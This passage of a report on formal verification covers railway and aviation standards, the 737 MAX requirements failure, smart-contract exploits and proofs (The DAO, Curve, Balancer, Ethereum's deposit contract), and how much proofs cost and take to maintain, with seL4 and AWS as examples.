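Even with these advantages, B has not spread far beyond railways. In a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, ClearSy extended the method to produce circuit designs. The circuits passed their tests and were about as large as hand-designed ones, but the approach found no market. Engineers had to describe each system at dozens of levels of detail, and the work tied up ClearSy's best specialists. One model went through 190 versions. A company that makes only one product cannot spread the cost of this work by reusing its models, as metro suppliers can across many lines.

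Published reviews probably make formal methods look better than they are. Ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works for ClearSy, know of no published account of a railway project in which formal methods substantially failed, although abandoned pilot projects suggest that some did. They also know of only one proper cost-benefit analysis, which estimated benefits at five times the cost for a protocol that hands trains from one control centre to the next. Most of the benefit was time saved for passengers, which does not help a supplier cover its engineering costs.

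The railway standard has since been revised, but the aviation guidance on formal methods has not. EN 50716, published in 2023, combines EN 50128 with the standard for software on trains. Ter Beek and colleagues report that it strongly recommends formal proof from SIL 1 to SIL 4, whereas EN 50128 did so mainly for SIL 3 and SIL 4. EN 50128 will remain in place until countries across Europe have fully adopted its successor. In aviation, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011) is still listed as the current edition.

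### The 737 MAX and unsafe requirements

Approving code does little good if its requirements are unsafe. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

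Investigators blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on the design of MCAS, the assumptions behind its safety assessment and other factors, not on a coding error in MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced a false sensor reading, which sets off several alarms at the same time.

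Suppose the requirement had been: "If the measured angle is above the limit, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, move the nose down." Engineers could have proved that the code met this requirement, and the aircraft would have been just as dangerous.

Another part of the software did violate its requirements. Every 737 MAX was supposed to warn the crew if the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. A proof might have caught this mistake, though MCAS would still have relied on one sensor.

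A system-level proof like the one for the Flushing line would have had to connect the measured angle with the real one, and this would have required assuming that the sensor was right, or that pilots would respond in time if it was wrong. The book of assumptions would then have named someone to check that assumption. This would have helped only if that person had tested it with ordinary crews and had the authority to reject the design.

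## Verifying smart contracts that attackers can profit from breaking

Someone who finds a fault in a smart contract may be able to take the money it holds, whereas nobody stood to gain from the faults in the 737 MAX. A smart contract is a short program that runs on a blockchain, a record of accounts that many computers keep in agreement. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) explain in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* that each contract on the Ethereum blockchain has a balance of ether, the network's currency, and storage that only its own code can change. Users call a contract by sending it a transaction. If the call fails, the network undoes whatever the call did.

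Smart contracts suit formal proof well because Ethereum limits their code to 24 kilobytes and nobody can edit it after deployment, so one proof can last as long as the contract. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) gives the example of WETH9, a contract that holds about 2.16 million ether and has 3,124 bytes of code compiled in 2017. But owners also can't patch faults in the code, and anyone can read it and call it with any input. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) cites $2.2 billion stolen from blockchain users and companies in 2024, though not all of it through faulty code.

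### A solvency invariant and The DAO

A contract that works like a bank is solvent if H ≥ S, where H is the ether it holds and S is the sum of its customers' recorded balances.

The Certora Prover, a widely used commercial tool, can check this invariant. According to *Phoenix* (2021), it translates the compiled code and a specification into formulas for an SMT solver. A static analyser simplifies the code first, and *Formally Verifying a Real World Smart Contract* (2023) attributes the tool's ability to handle real contracts to this step. The contract doesn't store S, so the engineer defines it for the proof and has the tool update it whenever the code changes a balance.

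As in the B method, every function must preserve the invariant. For a function that withdraws v, the tool asks the solver for numbers that satisfy

H ≥ S, H′ = H − v, S′ = S − v and H′ < S′.

No counterexample exists, because H′ − S′ = H − S. If the programmer had forgotten to lower the customer's balance, S′ would equal S, and the solver would find a counterexample such as H = S = v = 1.

These formulas treat the payment and the new balance as a single step, but paying another contract runs that contract's code. The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, paid out before it lowered the recipient's balance. Suppose such a fund holds 100 ether and records a balance of 10 for the attacker. When the first 10 arrive, the attacker's contract withdraws again, and the fund pays again because the recorded balance is still 10. Ten nested withdrawals empty the fund before it lowers the attacker's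 balance.

This kind of attack, called reentrancy, took about $60 million from The DAO in 2016. Ethereum's users recovered the money only by changing the rules of the whole network. No published proof had covered The DAO's code. A proof that rules out reentrancy must assume that an attacker can call any function during a payment. The invariant therefore has to hold at that moment too, which it does if the contract lowers the balance before sending the payment.

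Another common defence is a lock that blocks new calls until the first one ends. The exchange Curve used one shared lock for all functions that moved money in or out of a pool, but a faulty compiler gave each function its own. In July 2023 attackers took about $37 million from three of the affected pools. Baek re-created the attack on the deployed code. In this version, an attacker who owns all 2,000 shares in a pool withdraws 200 and, during the payment, adds money and receives 106 new shares. The withdrawal then records a total of 1,800 shares, although the attacker holds 1,906. Someone who verified Curve's source code and assumed the compiler was correct would have concluded that the lock worked.

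### Ethereum's deposit contract

People who want to help run Ethereum must first lock up ether in its deposit contract, which had received 2,565,727 deposits by October 2026. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*, by Park, Zhang and Rosu, describes a proof that the Ethereum Foundation paid for before the contract's launch. The Foundation would not accept a proof about the source code alone, because it considered the compiler immature. The team therefore proved the algorithm correct, then proved that the roughly 3,000 compiled instructions implemented it.

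The contract uses a Merkle tree to summarise all deposits in one number. Each leaf holds a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a deposit, and each node above holds a hash of the two below it. Recomputing a tree with 2³² leaves after every deposit would be far too expensive, so the contract stores only a few nodes from each level.

| Fault | Cause | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| A completely full tree gave the same result as an empty one | Algorithm | The proof failed |
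| One function returned a stray non-zero byte, which could mislead other contracts | Compiler | Checking compiled code |
| The contract accepted a malformed deposit of 196 bytes instead of 356, and the depositor would lose the money | Missing checks in the compiled code | Specifying what the contract must refuse |
| Deposits could stop working if the network raised the fees for certain operations | Compiler | The contract's developers reviewed the specification |

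The first fault arises because the algorithm reads only one binary digit of the deposit count for each level of the tree. In a tree with two levels and four leaves, the count for a full tree is 100 in binary, so the algorithm reads 00, the same as for an empty tree. The team had read this code and thought it was correct. Nobody could have made enough deposits to trigger the fault in practice, because each deposit needs at least one ether and fewer than 130 million ether exist.

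The last fault came from a missing requirement. The team had specified the contract under current fees and learned only late in the project that it also had to work under future fees.

The work took seven person-weeks, or about $34,000 at the rate assumed earlier, though the engineers were highly experienced. Part of the proof about the algorithm was done on paper. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) supplied a machine-checked proof.

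The deployed contract is a later rewrite, in another language, of the one that Park and colleagues verified. Baek notes that the follow-up proof of the rewrite covered an earlier draft and a different compiler release. Baek's own 2026 proof covers the exact bytes in use.

### MakerDAO's accounting equation

MakerDAO manages DAI, a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Users borrow DAI against collateral. In May 2022 about $6.5 billion of it existed. Its developers had relied since 2018 on what they called the "Fundamental Equation of DAI":

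all DAI = what borrowers owe + debt that no collateral backs.

The contract stores two numbers for each type of collateral, a base debt A and a multiplier r, so that it doesn't have to update every loan when fees build up. Together, borrowers using that collateral owe A × r. At a fee of 5% a year, r is 1.1025 after two years, so a new loan of 110.25 DAI adds 100 to A.

Earlier proofs had checked the contract one function at a time. *When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, describes how engineers used the Certora Prover to check whether every function preserved the equation. The proof failed for `init`, which prepares a new type of collateral by setting r to 1. The function first checks that r is 0, but it doesn't check A. If A is 100 and r is 0, borrowers owe nothing. After `init` runs, they owe 100, but no new DAI has been created to match that debt.

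The tool can start from any state that satisfies the equation, even one the contract can never reach, so engineers had to check whether the contract could reach this one. It could, because another function could lower r to 0 after people had borrowed. Only MakerDAO's governance and trusted contracts could call these functions, and governance already had the power to do worse damage, so no money was at risk. The test code in *fuzz vs fv* shows that a fuzzer also finds the violation, but whoever wrote the test already knew the equation could fail.

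Baek disproved a similar belief about the contract that handles withdrawal requests. Its published standard calculates a fee with integers of unlimited size, which Bentley's proof of binary search also assumed, but the deployed code uses 256-bit integers. A user can therefore pay less than the standard requires, though only when even the lower fee would be more than 10⁴⁷ times all the ether in existence.

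### The Balancer attack

On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools at Balancer, an exchange where users trade against shared pools of tokens. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports a loss of $121.1 million, of which emergency action protected or recovered $45.7 million. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) gives a same-day estimate of $128 million.

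The company Certora verified Balancer's stable pools in 2022. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the two main properties it proved were that users' shares in a pool never add up to more than the total supply and that a pool can't issue new shares unless its assets increase. Both properties can hold even if the value of a share falls.

The attack exploited rounding. When a user asked for an amount of a token, the pool multiplied that amount by an exchange rate and rounded down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack in which the pool multiplied 17 units by a rate of 1.058, rounded the result from 17.99 down to 17, and so charged the user too little.

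A simplified pool shows how such an error can become a large theft. Suppose one X is worth 1.5 Y, and the pool deals only in whole units. The pool rounds the price of one X down to 1 Y, so an attacker can buy two X separately for 1 Y each, then sell them together for 3 Y, making a profit of 1 Y. Each price is off by less than one unit, so a check that allows errors smaller than one unit passes every trade.

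Many tokens divide into 10¹⁸ units, so one unit is worth almost nothing. The attacker therefore shrinks the pool first. Balancer let users borrow shares during a batch of trades as long as they returned the shares by the end.

| Step | X in pool | Y in pool | Shares, minus those owed | Value of a share in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Borrow 999,900 shares and exchange them for tokens | 20 | 70 | 100 | 1 |
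| Repeat the three trades 50 times | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Buy 999,900 shares and repay the loan | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The attacker leaves with 500,000 Y, half the value of the pool. Only 50 Y of that came from rounding, and the rest came from selling shares at full price and buying them back at half price. At the end the shares still add up, and the pool received assets for every share it issued, so both properties proved in 2022 hold. If the pool had rounded prices up, two X would have cost 4 Y and sold for 3 Y, and the attacker would have lost money.

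Balancer's real price formula is more complicated, but the attackers also repeated groups of three trades in nearly empty pools, often taking 17 units from a balance of 18.

Several reviewers had come close to finding the flaw. A comment in the original code warned that rounding errors could appear if developers changed how the pool scaled amounts, and developers made such a change in July 2021. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the firm reported the rounding problem in another type of pool in October 2021, but could not tell whether it was exploitable. The firm's review of the pools that attackers later drained excluded the arithmetic library. OpenZeppelin's audits did not cover those pools.

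Balancer never regained its earlier revenue. *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Balancer Labs proposed closing the exchange in September 2026.

### When attackers search for the gap

The Pentium got about one random division in nine billion wrong, and Intel could reasonably argue that most users would never notice. If a contract paid out too much for one input in nine billion, an attacker would deliberately send that input. The break-even calculation for a contract therefore has to use the chance that an attacker finds the fault before the contract's owners do. That chance grows with the money at stake and falls with the cost of searching.

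A specification can also become inadequate while the code stays the same. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the biggest thefts used stolen keys and faulty access controls, and few in the industry worried about rounding. As developers blocked the easier attacks, attackers began exploiting arithmetic errors. They used a rounding flaw to empty Hundred Finance in 2023, and used the same flaw against other projects, including Sonne Finance in 2024. Certora's 2022 properties addressed the creation of shares from nothing, but by 2025 attackers were looking for other flaws.

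Since 2025, AI has made flaws easier to find, as the run that confirmed 948 in the Linux kernel shows. Attackers may now spend a few hours of computing to find a fault that wouldn't have justified weeks of a specialist's time. AI also helps defenders. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou report that AI agents proved that nine large contracts match their specifications, in 6 to 35 hours each. But an attacker needs only one gap, so defenders must specify every property that matters, and AI-written specifications also have errors.

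### Have the proved properties held?

Users want to know that their money is safe, and the properties Certora proved did not guarantee that. Companies that sell verification can reply that attacks have succeeded without violating the proved properties. Nothing in the published accounts of Balancer contradicts this, and it matches the record of seL4 and CompCert. The proofs are still useful in practice, since an owner who knows that a property holds can look for faults elsewhere.

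Certora says two further properties would have caught the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back must never produce a gain, and no operation may lower the value of a share. These are the right properties, but checking them in 2022 might still have missed the flaw, because Certora had replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with a simpler model. If a model of the pool in the example used exact prices, two X would cost 3 Y and sell for 3 Y. The tool would then prove that round trips are safe, even though the real pool loses money on them. *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (2026) similarly warns that its own Certora results hold only under the exact simplifications and assumptions used.

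Proofs about share value are possible with real integer arithmetic, at least for simpler exchanges. For the deployed code of Uniswap V2, Baek proves that

√(x × y) / shares,

where x and y are the pool's holdings of its two tokens, falls only when the exchange takes its own fee. The proof assumes that the tokens report their balances in a reasonable way. For Balancer's newer version, whose central contract is too complex for a full proof, Certora proved the round-trip property on a simplified pool and added tests.

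Industry statistics don't settle how much formal verification helps. As support for it, *ESBMC* cites a finding that only 20% of hacked projects had ever been audited, and that audited projects accounted for 10.8% of the losses. But an audit is not a proof, and the figures don't show how many of the projects that escaped attack had been audited.

Trail of Bits recommends using formal verification alongside fuzzing. It also recommends limiting how fast money can leave the contract, delaying sensitive actions, and including a way to pause the contract. These safeguards can reduce the loss from a fault that the specification doesn't cover.

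## Estimating the cost of a proof and of keeping it valid

Unlike a smart contract, most software keeps changing after its release, and any change can break the proof. A budget therefore has to cover repairs as well as the first proof.

### What verified projects have cost

The table below assumes $250,000 per person-year, as in the earlier estimate for Intel's proofs. The sizes of CertiKOS (a kernel), SeKVM (a hypervisor) and Ironclad (server software) come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. The figures for BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory, come from an earlier post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

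| System | Property proved | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Proof effort | Cost per code line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness | 8,700 | 165,000 | 19 | 20 person-years, 9 of them on reusable tools | $575, or $316 without the tools |
| CertiKOS | Functional correctness | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | – | – |
| SeKVM | Isolation of virtual machines | 3,800 | 24,000 | 6 | – | – |
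| Ironclad | Correctness and security of server programs | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 | – | – |
| BilbyFS, two operations | Functional correctness | 500 | 7,500 | 15 | 0.3 person-years | $150 |
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves like its source | – | 100,000 | – | 6 person-years | – |
| Ethereum deposit contract | Compiled code meets its specification | 3,000 instructions | – | – | 7 person-weeks | $11 per instruction |
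| Paris line 14 | Code preserves the invariants of its B model | 86,000 | 27,800 proof obligations | – | 7.1 person-months | $2 |

By these figures, a line of seL4 code took about 300 times as much effort to prove as a line of the metro software. But the metro figure counts only the proofs that needed human help. It leaves out the work of writing the models first, and a tool generated the code.

The proof-to-code ratio is just as misleading, because it depends on how much the proof shows. Heiser gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output has the right length and is in ascending order, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on passes. If it also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] still passes. To rule that out, the specification must require each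 number to occur equally often in both lists. Each stronger specification needs a longer proof of the same code, so the ratio looks worse as the guarantee improves.

The programming language and tools also affect how much effort a proof takes. BilbyFS's developers wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler generates C code along with a proof that the C is correct. People still had to write 15 lines of proof per line of code, not far below seL4's 19. But the effort per thousand lines was 0.6 person-years, compared with 1.4 for seL4, partly because BilbyFS is also more modular.

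Counts of proof lines can differ even for a single project. The often-quoted 200,000 lines for seL4 include some that a tool generated, so the table gives 165,000. Costs per line of code also depend on salaries. Klein and colleagues (2014) give $362 per line of code for the whole seL4 project, which implies about $139,000 per person-year. At $250,000 per person-year, the same work would cost about $650 per line.

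Their paper also corrects a typing error in the 2009 paper, which gave the rule of thumb for conventional high-security certification as $10,000 a line instead of $1,000. At the correct rate, certifying a kernel of seL4's size would cost $8.7 million, compared with about $5.7 million for seL4's design, code and proof.

### Did proof make seL4 25 times as expensive?

A 2012 article concluded from NICTA's numbers that verified development costs about 25 times as much as development with no verification, testing or quality control. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the seL4 team, suggested on the project's mailing list that the figure came from the total effort, which people then put at about 25 person-years. But 25 person-years is 25 times the effort only if an unverified kernel takes one person-year. Murray considers it meaningless to compare verified software with software of such poor quality.

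The multiple depends on what the project is compared with and on whether the cost of the tools counts. Klein and colleagues supply the figures for a fairer comparison:

| Effort for seL4 and its proof | Compared with seL4's own design and code (2.2 person-years) | Compared with a standard estimate for a program of this size (4 person-years) | Compared with Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel (6 person-years) |
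|---|---|---|---|
| Actual total: 22.7 person-years | 10 times | 5.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Without reusable tools: 13.7 | 6.2 times | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Team's estimate for a similar new kernel: 8 | 3.6 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |

This explains why team members have published different multiples. The 2014 paper gives about two, Heiser gives two to three, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues give about five in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. A company new to proof should plan with the top row, because it will have to develop its own tools and skills.

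### Predicting the size of a proof

seL4's developers kept detailed records, which researchers have used to look for ways of estimating proof effort in advance.

They found that, across kernel calls, the length of the specification rises in proportion to the length of the code, so either can be used to estimate the other. Function points, a standard measure of software size based on what the software lets users do, predicted code size poorly.

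Effort also rises in proportion to the length of the proof. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* reports this result from a 2014 study of nine seL4-related projects by Staples and colleagues. The kernel's correctness proof progressed at about 15,000 lines per person-year, excluding the tools, and its integrity proof at about 17,000. That is roughly $16 per line of proof. Other projects had different rates, so a team should measure its own.

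The length of the proof is harder to predict. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 proved statements, whose proofs total about 215,000 lines. The study measured the size of a statement by counting the separate definitions it uses. Within each project, proof length grew roughly with the square of this number, so a statement that uses 100 definitions will probably need a proof about four times as long as one that uses 50. A likely reason is that each additional piece of the system's state can interact with every piece of code that might change it.

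The pattern is much weaker when researchers include definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and an engineer can only guess beforehand which ones those will be. A later study of about 200 articles in a public archive of Isabelle proofs found that the pattern fit well in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among those 50.

The result also applies to individual statements, whereas a budget has to cover a whole system. If the square rule held across systems, scaling from seL4's figures would give about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which has 1,700 lines of specification, and about 13,500 for CertiKOS, which has 1,400. SeKVM's proof is close to that estimate at 24,000 lines, but CertiKOS's has 95,000, seven times the estimate.

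Suppose a team wants to verify a component with twice as much code and specification as seL4. It can base its estimate on the 6 person-years that the seL4 team estimated for proving a similar new kernel, or on the 11 person-years that the original proof took, excluding the effort of developing the tools.

| Starting figure | If effort grows in proportion to size | If effort grows with the square of size |
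|---|---|---|
| 6 person-years | 12 | 24 |
| 11 person-years | 22 | 44 |

A reasonable planning figure is 24 person-years, or $6 million, with a range from $3 million to $11 million. CertiKOS shows that the cost could exceed even the top of that range. But these estimates are based on proofs that people wrote by hand, and AI has since made proofs cheaper to write.

Splitting the component can reduce the proof effort. If it consists of two independent halves, each the size of seL4, the lower starting figure gives 12 person-years instead of 24, plus the work of proving that the halves fit together. But Heiser doubts that this would have helped with seL4, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else.

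### How a change breaks a proof

A proof can fail even when a change leaves the program's behaviour exactly the same. Take a function that returns the last digit of a number:

```
lastDigit(n) = n mod 10
```

To prove that the result is below 10, an engineer might tell the proof assistant to replace `lastDigit` with its definition, then apply a known fact about `mod`. Now a programmer moves the calculation into a separate function:

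```
helper(n) = n mod 10
lastDigit(n) = helper(n)
```

Replacing `lastDigit` with its definition now gives `helper(n)`, and the fact about `mod` does not directly apply to that expression. The proof fails until someone adds an instruction to replace `helper` with its definition too.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs still work after a program is refactored. They made 458 changes to small Lean programs, used Lean to confirm that each change preserved the program's behaviour, and then rechecked the old proofs. When a change moved code into a new function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with between 13.3% and 26.8% of the proofs written by three AI systems that specialise in proofs.

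Most of the broken proofs were easy to fix. Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 human-written proofs that Mandiga and Li tried it on, and 58 of the 85 AI-written ones. The programs with human-written proofs were typically one line long, and nobody had written those proofs to survive changes, so the survival rates may not apply to large projects.

Changing an invariant takes far more work. In the train-door example, every operation had to preserve the rule that no door is open while the train is moving. If an engineer rewrites `stop`, only the proof for `stop` needs to be revisited. But if the railway decides to let doors open below walking speed, someone must prove the new rule for the starting state and all four operations, and check any other proof that relied on the old rule.

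Klein and colleagues recorded how much proof work different changes to seL4 required:

| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New kernel call that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
| Faster path for sending messages | – | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method, with a new kernel-wide invariant | – | 9 person-months |
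| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 18–24 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | – | About 12 person-months |

A reply capability lets a program answer a message once and then disappears. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, but it made the kernel create and delete capabilities in many more places, where some of those conditions did not hold. The team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Adding interrupts and address spaces affected about ten times as much code but took at most twice as long, because the existing invariants needed only small adjustments.

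An assumption can remain in a proof after it has become false, as a recent repair to CertiGC shows. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds and frees memory that other programs no longer use. It saves time by checking newer objects separately from older ones. The original proof assumed that no older object points to a newer one, which was true as long as programs could not modify objects after creating them. When the developers decided to allow modifications, they needed a weaker invariant, that the collector has a record of every pointer from an older object to a newer one.

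*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped with the repair. The repair took 12 days, 415 prompts and 59.3 hours of agent activity, and affected 18 files. People had already spent more than a year preparing the code and parts of the proof. Codex proposed the new invariant, and Wang decided it was the right one.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on the eighth day. Two days later, an audit found that the garbage collector's specification still assumed that no older object points to a newer one, so the guarantee for the C code would have excluded the programs that the new feature was for. A budget for repairs should therefore include time for someone to reread the theorem and its assumptions, even if the checker accepts the proof.

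### Keeping proofs up to date

The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after every change to the code, so engineers quickly see which parts have broken. The layered structure also limits how much of the proof a change breaks. The integrity proof is about the abstract specification, so a change to the C code doesn't affect it as long as the code still refines that specification. This structure also reduced the effort needed for the first integrity proof, which took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team would have expected for a proof directly about the code.

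Some tools can repair broken proofs. PUMPKIN PATCH extracts a patch from a person's fix to one Rocq proof and uses it to repair related proofs. Baldur uses a language model to rewrite a failed proof in response to the checker's error messages.

The team also chooses its changes carefully. Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the leaders of the verification, wrote that the developers try new features on an unverified branch, where some remain for a long time. Anyone who wants a verified feature outside the team's plans has to pay for it. He called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art".

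This approach has kept seL4's proofs valid since 2009, but the amount of proof to maintain had grown from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000 by 2017. The kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C. Much of the growth in the proofs came from new security properties and support for more processors.

Large features can take years to reach the verified kernel. In 2017 *Provably Trustworthy Systems* listed real-time scheduling for mixed-criticality systems among seL4's recent additions. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof in June 2026, and only for RISC-V. The feature changed much of the kernel's code and the calls that programs use. The work also had to wait for people and money, so the nine-year delay doesn't measure the labour involved. But a customer who needs both a new feature and a proof of it should ask when the proof will be ready.

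Verified code rarely needs bug fixes, which are among the most common reasons for changing ordinary software, and this saves some of the work of keeping the proof valid. The exceptions are faults like those of July 2026, in which the model of the hardware was wrong.

### Amazon's continuously checked proofs

Amazon's s2n library encrypts internet traffic. The company Galois first verified the library's code for HMAC, a method of detecting altered messages. Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* explains that the proof reduced questions about 103 lines of code to questions about three lines of Cryptol, a language for specifying cryptographic algorithms.

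Galois's tool, SAW, checks the code against its specification largely automatically. It repeats the check whenever a developer changes the code, and it often succeeds without help because it rebuilds most of the proof each time. In one year of changes, engineers had to update the HMAC proof by hand only three times. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill write in *Formal Methods at Scale* that such proofs need careful design at the start, and that companies would not adopt them unless they could usually be rerun automatically.

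*Verification is Engineering* (2020), a talk about the project, says that verified Amazon code grew from about 200 lines of C to nearly 3,000 since 2017, with "a huge increase in code change and proof maintenance cost".

Proofs were still manageable to maintain a few years later for AWS-LC, a larger cryptographic library. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) reports about 16 proof fixes in 2023 and 616 proposed code changes, so at most about one change in 38 required a proof fix. The full set of proofs runs in about 30 minutes.

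This record is better than many engineers would expect. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people in industry and universities, reports a consensus that verification should target "frozen" code because proofs are so hard to maintain. Cryptographic code is a favourable case, though. Published standards fix what each function must compute, so programmers can rewrite the code for speed without changing the specification.

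### Drawing up a budget

1. **Price the specification separately.** seL4's two specifications took about 5% of the effort that went into the kernel's own specifications and proofs. For New York's Canarsie line, formalising the requirements took about half of the total. The share will be high if the requirements are unclear or spread across many documents.
2. **Try a small part first.** Choose a function that interacts with much of the system, since an isolated one will make the work look too easy. Record the size of the statement, the length of the proof and the hours spent. Then scale up both in proportion and with the square of the size, as in the example above.
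3. **Update the estimate as the work goes on.** *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to the end.
4. **Count past changes.** Go through a year of the code's history and separate local changes from those that would have altered an invariant.
5. **Test a tool upgrade.** Run a copy of the proof with the next version of the proof assistant and measure how long the repairs take. Staying on an old version only postpones this work.

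This example assumes a component of about 1,000 lines that stays in use for five years. The first proof takes one person-year, midway between the rates for BilbyFS and seL4. The effort for changes is based on changes to seL4, and the other quantities are assumptions that each project should replace with its own figures.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3 person-months | $63,000 |
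| First proof | 1 person-year | $250,000 |
| Local changes | 20 a year, at 2.5 days each | $57,000 a year |
| Changes to an invariant | One every two years, at 17% of the first proof | $21,000 a year |
| Tool upgrades | 1 person-month a year | $21,000 a year |

Upkeep costs $99,000 a year, or $495,000 over five years. That is more than the $313,000 for the specification and first proof, and brings the five-year total to about $810,000.

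Local changes are the largest part of the upkeep. If only one in 38 needed a proof repair, as with AWS-LC, their cost would fall from $57,000 a year to about $1,500, and the five-year total would be about $530,000. For code that changes this often, the owner could pay almost twice as much for a first proof that usually reruns without repair and still spend less over the five years.

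## Deciding how much to prove and overcoming the barriers to adoption

When researchers ask why companies verify so little software, people mention skills and tools more often than cost, though a five-year bill of $810,000 for 1,000 lines of code would put many companies off.

### Surveys and interviews

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) questioned leading specialists, including three Turing Award winners. Of the 170 invited, 130 answered. Each could choose up to 12 obstacles to industrial use from a list of 17. About 72% chose engineers' lack of training, 67% the limits of academic tools, and 67% poor integration into companies' design processes. Only 27% chose high cost with no immediate benefit. Most thought that formal methods pay for themselves, usually in the medium to long term. These experts have built their careers on formal methods,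 so they may be less inclined to blame the methods than engineers' lack of training.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, reached a broader group through mailing lists and online forums. The updated paper covers 216 people who answered between August 2017 and March 2019. Half had used formal methods as engineers or consultants, while 46 had never used them outside a course or laboratory. They rated scaling up to large systems the toughest of seven challenges, followed by skills, with maintaining proofs last. Practitioners worried more about scale, and people without practical experience worried more about skills. People who planned to reduce their use of formal methods blamed weak tools most. Only 1–2% of the people the survey reached seem to have answered it, so the exact rankings may not hold more widely. But the conclusions are nearly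 the same as those of a 1993 British survey.

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, researchers approached 56 people, interviewed 30 and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nearly all the interviewees discussed industrial projects, but only nine worked in industry, and 17 helped develop tools they used. Interviewees raised the need for expertise in 19 interviews, slow tools in 16, proof maintenance in 12, and the balance of cost and benefit in 10.

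Proof maintenance is therefore a leading barrier in the interviews but ranks last among the seven challenges in the survey, probably because the two groups used different methods. The interviews covered only deductive proof, where people often have to repair the argument themselves after a change. The survey also included users of model checkers, which can repeat a search automatically. These users were much less likely to call maintenance tough than users of theorem provers, who were among the most likely to do so.

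Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, analysed 1,420 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, most of them about the tools Dafny and Frama-C, and surveyed 31 practitioners. They found similar obstacles, mainly steep learning curves and poor usability.

None of these studies concentrated on companies that had considered verification and decided against it. Cost may well rank higher among them.

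### A trial on electronic-warfare software

The trial at BAE Systems that produced more than 160,000 warnings was part of a DARPA programme. Li and colleagues wanted tools that skilled C++ developers with no training in formal methods could use on an electronic-warfare codebase. They listed 13 free tools and closely examined six, along with an ordinary code checker for comparison.

| Kind of tool | Examples | Outcome |
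|---|---|---|
| Proof assistants and similar systems | Coq, ACL2, PVS | The team excluded them at the start because the engineers did not want to learn a specification language |
| Model checkers for designs | – | The team had few models and found no tool to generate them from C++ |
| Provers that need annotations | Frama-Clang, CN | The team tried them on small examples, and the engineers thought they would take too much time |
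| Analysers that need no annotations | Clang's analyser, Infer, IKOS, ESBMC | The engineers preferred these |

In one example, the team had to write seven lines of annotations for Frama-Clang to prove that a five-line loop adding the numbers from 0 to 9 gives a positive result. The annotations included a list of the variables that the loop changes. The engineers had no written requirements for individual functions, so they would also have had to work out what to prove. The provers also could not handle some common library functions, such as the one that returns the smaller of two numbers.

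The analysers were easier to run, but about 40,000 of the warnings were in library code. No single analyser covered every kind of fault the team cared about. Clang's analyser, for instance, found the memory leak that IKOS missed. Li and colleagues do not report that the team adopted any of these tools permanently.

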